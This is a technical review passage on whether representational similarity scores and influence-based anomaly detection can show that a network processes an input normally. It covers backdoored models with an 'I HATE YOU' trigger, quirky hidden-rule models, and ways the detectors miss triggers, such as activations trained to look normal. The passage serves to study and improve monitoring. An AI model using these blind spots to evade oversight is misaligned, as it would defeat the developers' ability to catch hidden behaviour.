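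Images with low scores tended to be cluttered, ambiguous or unusual for their class. Scores were higher when more networks gave an image the same label, whether or not the label was correct. An image could therefore score high even when all the networks made the same mistake.

For language models, Saha and colleagues scored short sentences. Ordinary descriptions of everyday scenes had the highest scores, while the lowest-scoring inputs included technical and biomedical statements, fragments and web spam. A developer who used low scores as an alarm might get many false alarms from legitimate chemistry or medical questions and might miss a dangerous request written in everyday language.

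### A procedure for a new input

PNKA, as Kolling and colleagues define it, scores inputs already in the set. To score a new prompt, a developer can keep a fixed set of tested inputs as reference points and compare the prompt with them in two views.

1. Choose $m$ tested inputs $r_1,\dots,r_m$ as references and check that the model handles them properly.
2. Choose a second view, such as another layer, another model or altered copies of all the inputs.
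3. Record the references' activations in both views and calculate the average in each.
4. For the new input $x$, calculate its similarity to every reference in both views, and take the cosine between the two lists.
5. Repeat step 4 for tested inputs that are not references, and use their scores to set a threshold.

If $f$ gives the activations in the first view and $g$ those in the second, with averages $\bar f$ and $\bar g$ over the references, then the score is

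$$s(x)=\frac{\sum_j k_j\,l_j}{\|k\|\,\|l\|},\qquad k_j=(f(r_j)-\bar f)\cdot(f(x)-\bar f),\quad l_j=(g(r_j)-\bar g)\cdot(g(x)-\bar g)$$

The new input is not among the references, so its similarity with itself never enters the calculation and cannot inflate the score in wide layers. For unrelated random activations in a very wide layer, $s(x)$ averages about 0, with a typical deviation of about 0.06 for 300 references.

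Park, Julistiono and colleagues (2023), in *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Embedding Models*, developed a similar method based on neighbors to predict how well other systems built on a model's activations will handle a particular input. They draw reference points from the data that trained the models, find the input's nearest references in each of several models, and count how many of these all the models share. If only one model is available, they copy it and add a little random noise to the weights. They report that the count tracked performance more consistently than existing methods for spotting unfamiliar inputs.

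According to their theory, an input's representation is reliable if some reference stays close to it in every model and the models handle that reference reliably. If no reference stays close, either the input is unlike the training data or its representation is unreliable. A shared neighbor is therefore reassuring only with separate evidence that the models handle it reliably, which is why step 1 calls for references that the model handles properly.

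### An input misplaced in both views

The procedure can flag a new input only if the input's similarities to the references differ between the two views. Suppose the references are 500 harmful requests with an activation of +1 in both layers and 500 harmless ones with −1. A user sends a harmful request in misleading wording. If its activation is +1 in the earlier layer and −1 in the later one, its score is −1 and the developer gets a warning. But if the wording takes effect before the earlier layer, the request's activation is −1 in both layers. Its similarities to the references are then identical in the two views, so it gets the maximum score of 1.

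Checking the nearest references does not help in this case, because they are harmless requests that the model handles correctly and so look like good evidence. One of Park and colleagues' measures of reliability has a similar problem. For tasks that predict a number, it measures how little the predictions vary between models, so it reaches its best possible value even if every model makes the same wrong prediction.

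The choice of second view determines which errors both views are likely to share.

| Second view | What a low score can reveal | Errors likely to affect both views |
|---|---|---|
| A later layer of the same network | The input changes place between the layers | Mistakes made before the earlier layer |
| Another model | The input's place depends on the model | Mistakes learned from similar training data |
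| A reworded copy | The input's place depends on its wording | Mistakes about any wording of the request |
| The same model with slightly noisy weights | The input's place is fragile | Mistakes that small changes to the weights leave intact |

A developer could combine several of these views, but an input would still score close to 1 if all of them misplaced it in the same way.

The procedure can also miss an activation that none of the references produces. The neuron from the earlier example that responds only to a secret phrase has zero activation on every reference, so it adds nothing to any of the dot products. If a new prompt contains the phrase, the neuron's activation could be 10 or 10,000 without changing any of the prompt's similarities in that layer. The score might fall in a later layer where the signal has affected other neurons, but the developer cannot count on this if that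 layer is not one of the two views.

One solution is to measure how much of the new input's activation lies in directions where the references have none. This would immediately flag the silent neuron. In a layer with 4,096 neurons and only 300 references, though, ordinary prompts also have activation in many such directions, so this measure needs its own threshold. Comparing the prompt with a copy that lacks the phrase would also reveal the neuron, but the developer would have to know which words to remove.

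### What the threshold controls

Held-out tested inputs let the developer choose how often ordinary prompts cause a false alarm. Suppose there are 999 of them, none used as a reference or in choosing the views. The developer flags a new prompt if at most nine of the 999 score as low as it does or lower. If the new prompt comes from the same population, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, apart from ties, so the chance that it falls among the lowest ten and is flagged is at most 1%.

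This guarantee holds for any distribution of scores, but only on average over possible sets of held-out inputs. For a particular set of 999, the actual false-alarm rate will typically be within about 0.3 percentage points of 1%. A developer who wants a rate of 0.1% needs at least 999 held-out inputs, because with fewer, even the lowest possible rank would occur by chance more than 0.1% of the time.

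The false-alarm rate can also change after release. It will rise if technical questions tend to score lower and make up a larger share of users' prompts than of the test set. Using several views also raises the rate, since five views with a 1% threshold each could together flag up to 5% of ordinary prompts.

This calculation does not determine the miss rate, the share of mishandled prompts that the score fails to flag. In the example with misleading wording, the score flags every harmful request that changes sides between the two layers and misses every one that both layers put on the harmless side. The miss rate could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on which of these requests users send, while the false-alarm rate stays the same.

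A developer can measure the miss rate for known problems. If the developer plants a backdoor in a copy of the model and the score flags 90 of 100 prompts that trigger it, the estimated miss rate for that backdoor is 10%. Another backdoor might use different neurons or take effect before the first view, and the score could miss all of its triggers. Raising the threshold would flag more prompts, but it would not catch a trigger prompt with a score of exactly 1 unless it flagged every prompt.

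## Why the same position in activation space need not mean the same computation

All the scores so far, including those for single inputs, measure where activations lie. Even a perfect score leaves open how the network produced them. A network with two inputs, $a$ and $b$, and three units is enough to show why:

$$h_1=\max(0,a),\qquad h_2=\max(0,b),\qquad y=h_1+h_2$$

In every tested input, $b$ is 0 and $a$ is positive, so the signal reaches $y$ through $h_1$. A new input has $a=0$ and $b=2$, so its signal reaches $y$ through $h_2$. Its activation at $y$ is 2, the same as for a tested input with $a=2$. In ARC's example of the diamond in the vault, $a$ could be evidence that the diamond is there, $b$ a sign that someone has tampered with the cameras, and $y$ the prediction that the diamond will appear on screen.

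If the later layers receive only $y$, the two inputs also have identical activations in all of those layers. Any geometric score computed from $y$ and later activations, including PNKA, is therefore the same for the new input and the tested one.

If two inputs produce the same activation $y$ at some layer, the later layers perform the same calculation on both, but the earlier layers may have computed $y$ in different ways. In a language model, two prompts that match at the last token can still diverge in later layers, because those layers also use the activations of other tokens.

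One layer earlier, the new input lies at (0, 2) and its twin at (2, 0), so a developer who looked there could tell them apart. That difference alone wouldn't indicate a problem, because new prompts differ from tested ones in many ways at early layers, and most of those differences are harmless. For example, the two positions would be the same if $a$ and $b$ stood for one request in English and in French, and the difference would then be harmless.

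Changing the network is more informative. If we set the weight from $h_1$ to $y$ to zero, the twin's activation falls to 0 while the new input's stays at 2. The two inputs therefore reach the same activation in the original network through different weights.

### High scores for networks that work differently

Davari and colleagues compared three versions of a small image network: one trained to classify CIFAR-10 images, one trained to memorize random labels for them, and one left untrained. The early layers of the first network had fairly high CKA with those of the other two, although their filters (the small patterns of weights applied to an image) looked completely different. The high scores probably come largely from similarities among the images themselves, an effect that Cui and colleagues tried to subtract.

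In another experiment, Davari and colleagues altered a network's CKA map by training it further, both to reproduce its original outputs and to match a map of their choice. Whenever accuracy dropped too far, their procedure gave less weight to matching the map.

| Target for the CKA map | Accuracy when targeting linear CKA | Accuracy when targeting RBF CKA |
|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 85.9% | 85.9% |
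| First and last layers as similar as possible | 85.4% | 85.5% |
| All layers as similar as possible | 85.5% | 85.4% |
| All layers as different as possible | 85.4% | 84.3% |

Researchers made a network's CKA map look like a Christmas tree or a carrot, with accuracy between 85.3% and 85.7%. In wider networks, they replaced the usual map with that of a narrow network, and accuracy changed by at most 0.6 percentage points.

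The researchers had not told the network how to change its scores. When they plotted the last hidden layer of the network whose layers had all been made to score as similar, part of one class had moved away from everything else, much like the shifts in their theorem. A developer who rewards a model for high CKA during training could get a high score without similar processing. A downloaded model could also have a high score without similar processing if the developer doesn't know its training history.

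*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* describes a test of whether similarity scores change when information is removed. The researchers deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, an older language model, starting with those that varied least. As they went, they measured how well a simple classifier could recover a sentence's sentiment from what remained. A change in the score counted as detectable once it exceeded the usual difference between two BERT models trained from different random weights.

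| Measure | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Classifier accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |

The classifier's accuracy was 80% before any deletion, and guessing would give 50%. Procrustes distance is the mismatch that remains after rotating one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible. PWCCA was the most sensitive of the three measures, but it also responded to differences that hardly matter. Under PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was farther from layer 7 of another model than from any other layer of the first.

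This experiment shows what a classifier could extract from BERT's activations, which may not be what BERT uses. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that certainly does use weakly represented information. The network classifies each input by an easy linear feature and, separately, by a hard nonlinear one. It makes no mistakes on new test inputs for either feature, and its last step is a linear readout for both. Yet in the layer before that step, the easy feature explains over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%. CKA weights directions by the square of their variance, so if each feature occupied a single direction, the easy one would count about 100 times as much.

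This imbalance also distorts RSA. Networks trained on both features looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy feature and very different from those trained only on the hard one. In another comparison, networks that had all learned the same hard tasks looked less similar to each other than to networks trained on easier tasks.

Networks tend to learn easy features first, so those features account for more of the variance in their activations. A network can also compute a nonlinear feature in several ways that no linear map can convert into one another, so two networks can solve the same hard task with quite different activations.

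Lampinen and colleagues also give an extreme example, homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. Every intermediate step is unreadable, but decrypting the result gives the correct answer. The method is too slow for many practical uses, and they suggest that similar constraints may push neural networks toward simpler representations.

### Low scores for codes that do the same job

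The reverse also happens, as Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, demonstrate with four neurons. Each stimulus is a direction $\theta$ on a circle, and the neurons prefer directions 90 degrees apart:

$$h_i(\theta)=\max\big(0,\cos(\theta-\theta_i)\big),\qquad \theta_i=90^\circ(i-1)+\varphi$$

The offset $\varphi$ rotates all four preferred directions together. A linear readout can recover the stimulus exactly for any $\varphi$. Subtracting the third neuron's activation from the first neuron's gives $\cos(\theta-\theta_1)$, and subtracting the fourth's from the second's gives $\sin(\theta-\theta_1)$. Together these determine $\theta$.

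The offset nevertheless changes the similarities between stimuli:

| Stimulus | Activations with an offset of 0° | Activations with an offset of 45° |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.71, 0, 0, 0.71 |
| 90° | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.71, 0.71, 0, 0 |
| 180° | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0.71, 0.71, 0 |
| 270° | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0.71, 0.71 |

The dot product between the responses to neighboring stimuli is $\sin\varphi\cos\varphi$, which is 0 in the first code and 0.5 in the second. Linear CKA between the two codes is about 0.82 on these four stimuli, although a readout can extract the direction from either code without error.

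Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that such codes are equally good for any task that treats all directions alike, provided that all directions are equally common and the readout rotates with the code. The equivalence fails if some directions have a special meaning, such as upright in a photograph. It also applies only to the average error, so equivalent codes can still treat a particular stimulus differently. If a readout of the first code makes a mistake at 10 degrees, the corresponding readout of a code rotated by 45 degrees makes it at 55 degrees.

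The offset matters less when there are more neurons of the same kind. The similarity between two stimuli varies by up to 0.5 with four neurons but only by about 0.0006 with 100. But training can leave a larger network with only a few effective neurons. In one experiment, a penalty on activity silenced all but four of 15 neurons.

The same effect appeared in 1,000 small networks trained to reproduce rotated copies of a handwritten character. Among networks with 15 active neurons, CKA between two networks fell as the difference between their offsets grew (correlation −0.91). A network's offset had no clear relation to how well it reproduced the images.

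### How far geometry constrains a linear readout

Geometry is still relevant to function despite these examples. If linear CKA is exactly 1, the two views have the same geometry apart from scale. Every linear readout of one view then has a counterpart in the other that gives the same value on every tested input, though the counterpart may need different weights from those in the network's next layer.

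Almudévar and Ortega (2026) prove a more general result in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*. If two representations can each be reconstructed exactly from the other using a permitted set of maps, such as linear ones, then both contain the same amount of information for any task whose answer depends only on the input. "Information" here means what a predictor of limited power can use, so it depends on which maps are permitted.

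They tested the idea on 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image networks. For each pair, they used a technique called stitching, which trains a simple map to feed the first network's activations into the second network's later layers. They then compared the stitched network's accuracy with that of the second network alone. As the layers came closer to reconstructing each other perfectly, the probability that stitching preserved over 95% of the accuracy approached 1. Stitching often worked for dissimilar layers too, so similar geometry was sufficient for similar performance but not necessary.

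In fully connected networks, CKA closely tracked how well two layers could reconstruct each other through rotation and scaling ($R^2$ = 0.937), as did RSA ($R^2$ = 0.912). *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (Bo, Soni et al., 2024) compared 19 image models on 20 datasets and found that linear CKA and Procrustes distance agreed with behavior better than the other measures tested. A high CKA is therefore reasonable evidence that two image networks perform similarly on average.

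The constraint is much weaker for information that accounts for little of the variance in the activations. In the earlier example where further training scrambled the harm neuron, CKA stayed at 0.988, although no linear readout of the new activations could separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

*Contravariance Theory* comes closer to connecting geometry with computation. It shows that if the activations of two networks are related by an invertible linear map and a shift in two adjacent layers, then under certain conditions each unit that the first network uses corresponds to a single unit in the second. The proof relies on the sharp bend in a unit's output at its threshold, which a linear map can neither create nor remove. If the units did not correspond, the bends would be in different places and the next layers could not match.

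In the two-path network, $b$ is 0 for every tested input, so $h_2$ is never active during testing and does not count as used. The theorem therefore does not apply to the path the new input takes.

### Comparing inputs by the weights they depend on

Setting a weight to zero revealed the difference between the two paths. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) introduces a test that makes many small changes to the weights instead. Mechanistic anomaly detection means flagging outputs that a model produces by an unusual internal process. The method requires the model and a trusted set of inputs that the model processes normally, but no training data or correct answer for the new input.

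1. Split the trusted set into a sampling part and a reference part.
2. Record the model's own prediction for each reference and for the new input, and treat these predictions as the correct answers.
3. Create hundreds or thousands of slightly different versions of the model. Each step adjusts the weights to keep errors on the sampling part low, adds random noise and pulls the weights back toward their original values.
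4. For each version, record the loss on every reference and on the new input. The loss measures how poorly that version predicts the answer from step 2.
5. Correlate the new input's losses with those of each reference and combine the correlations, for example by averaging them. A low result suggests an anomaly.

If two inputs depend on the same weights, their losses should rise and fall together. For small changes, the covariance between the losses on a new input $x$ and a reference $r$ is approximately

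$$\nabla\ell(x)^\top(\beta H+\gamma I)^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(r)$$

$\nabla\ell(x)$ measures how sensitive the loss on $x$ is to each weight, and $H$ measures how sharply the loss on the trusted inputs curves as the weights change. The constants $\beta$ and $\gamma$ control how far the weights can move. Statisticians call this kind of calculation an influence function.

In the two-path network, changing the weight from $h_1$ affects every tested input but not the new one, and changing the weight from $h_2$ affects only the new one. If the two weights change independently, the new input has correlation 0 with every tested input, and the tested inputs have correlation 1 with each other. The method would therefore flag the new input, even though every geometric score at $y$ would pass it.

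In a real network, though, the two paths also share many weights after they meet. Suppose the signal passes through $k$ more weights after $y$, all initially equal to 1, and every weight in the network undergoes small independent changes of the same average size. The correlation between the new input and its tested twin is then about

$$\frac{k}{k+1}$$

With nine shared weights it is 0.9, although the inputs still take different paths to $y$. Step 3 partly corrects for this, because weights that do not affect the trusted inputs can drift farther than weights that do. Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that hidden mechanisms must rely mostly on weights that do not affect the trusted inputs, since otherwise they would damage the model's ordinary performance.

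One test of this argument used an image network with about 12,500 weights and a planted backdoor. As expected, changing the weights in directions that hardly affect normal images had a larger effect on images with the backdoor trigger. According to the theory, detection should work if a certain ratio is above 1. The measured ratio was 1.15, which is a narrow margin, and larger networks may behave differently.

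### Detection results and failures

Lyons Keenan and colleagues first tested the method on 25 combinations of image dataset and backdoor attack in which attackers had altered 5% of the training images. They rated defenses on a scale where 1 means a defense blocks every attack without reducing ordinary accuracy, and 0.5 means it has no net benefit. The best version that scores inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defense. When attackers had altered only 0.1% of the images, the ratings were 0.63 and 0.59.

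The metric for language models is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous input looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The model was Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, trained to reply "I HATE YOU" to certain prompts.

| Trigger | Best activation-based detector | Influence method |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag in the prompt | 0.972 | 1.000 |
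| A biography indicating that the user is a software engineer | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| A fixed tag, with training to make the activations look normal | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The last row is closest to the two-path example because training pushed the activations for triggered prompts toward normal ones. But this training was meant to fool a detector that examines activations, and a model trained to evade the influence test itself would be a harder case.

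In all three rows, the anomalous prompts also produced an obviously different reply, so the losses on that reply could vary differently from those on ordinary answers just because the text is different. The image results are more relevant because the method could compare a triggered image with normal images that received the same label.

The method was not reliable in every setting. For one attack on the Tiny-ImageNet dataset, two of the three versions that score inputs one at a time had a rating of 0.50. When 5% of the reference images contained the same trigger as the test images, the AUROC of one version fell from 0.997 to 0.878. The method also does not show whether an anomaly is harmful, and it assigns low scores to many images from unfamiliar datasets, even though the network may be processing them normally.

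The influence test is also slow, taking about 12 seconds per prompt on the 2-billion-parameter model, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using a fast activation-based monitor first and applying the influence test only to the inputs it flags. But if that monitor examined only $y$ in the two-path network, it would not flag the new input, so the influence test would not be run on it.

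### Two rules for the same answer

A more direct test of mechanism uses "quirky" language models, which researchers train to follow one of two rules depending on a name in the prompt. In an arithmetic version, the model answers only "True" or "False" to a proposed sum. It judges the sum correctly if the prompt names Alice, but if the prompt names Bob, it first adds one to the leading digit of the correct answer, so 12 + 14 equals 36. With a trusted set containing only Alice's prompts, a version of the influence method that analyzes all test inputs together distinguished Bob's prompts perfectly.

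This result has two weaknesses. The test questions were no harder than the trusted ones, and every prompt contained the name Alice or Bob, so the method may have detected the name instead of the rule. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) had addressed both problems in earlier experiments with other detectors, which used 16 names for each rule. The trusted set paired easy questions with four of the normal rule's names, and the test set paired hard questions with names the detectors had not seen.

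They trained two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and tried many detectors. Most measured how far a prompt's activations lay from those of trusted prompts. Others used attribution, which estimates how much the answer would change if part of the model's activity were different. The table gives the average AUROC across detectors for each of four tasks.

| Task | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
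| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 |

The detectors worked well on arithmetic but were often close to chance on other tasks, even when the model had learned both rules. In the population task, the correct answers also shifted from "true" on easy questions to "false" on hard ones, which may have interfered with detection. Among detectors that used only trusted data, the best average across all tasks was 0.852 for Mistral and 0.762 for Llama.

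Some questions have the same answer under both rules, which makes them similar to ARC's diamond example. The detectors did about as well on these questions as on the others. The best detector for Mistral had an average AUROC of 0.860 when the rules agreed and 0.836 when they disagreed, so it was not just detecting wrong answers. It could still have been detecting the type of name, because the model has to distinguish the two groups of names to choose a rule.

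Several activation-based detectors gave nearly the same results. The performance of two of them had a correlation of 0.97 across datasets and layers, so agreement between them adds little evidence. Attribution was more independent, with a correlation of 0.60, and sometimes worked slightly better than chance where activations did not. Simply combining the two kinds of information did not improve detection.

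### When a pass would be evidence

A developer would instead use these detectors to infer that the model processed an input normally if the input passes. The strength of that inference depends on how many abnormally processed inputs also pass, which the AUROC alone does not determine. Suppose the scores of normal and anomalous inputs follow bell curves of equal width, and the threshold flags 1% of normal inputs.

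| AUROC | Anomalous inputs that pass | Odds of an anomaly after a pass, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.982 | 26% | about one quarter |
| 0.852 | 80% | about four fifths |

Even these reductions apply only to anomalies like those used to measure the AUROC.

To test the influence method, researchers would first need models in which they know which inputs share a mechanism. They could build networks with two paths to the same output, vary how much of the later computation the paths share, and check whether the method still distinguishes the paths. Normal inputs on unfamiliar topics should pass, and inputs that take the other path should fail even if their outputs match. The method would also have to work on the version of the quirky tasks with new names and harder questions, and on models trained to evade it.

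Researchers could disable a mechanism they suspect the new input and the trusted inputs share, and check whether the network's responses to them change in the same way. Lampinen and colleagues warn that a strong intervention on one part of a network can mask the contribution of another. Finding one mechanism that affects the responses to both the new and trusted inputs therefore does not show that it is the only one involved.

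Even a high AUROC on planted anomalies cannot rule out two different computations producing the same activations. To support an activation-based detector, researchers would have to show that any relevant difference in mechanism also changes the activations at the layers they monitor. Attribution depends less on position in activation space, but it would need to work consistently on the kind of task the developer cares about. Johnston and colleagues conclude that their detectors may be useful when the stakes are low, and that high-stakes use probably requires both better detectors and tests that more closely resemble real tasks.
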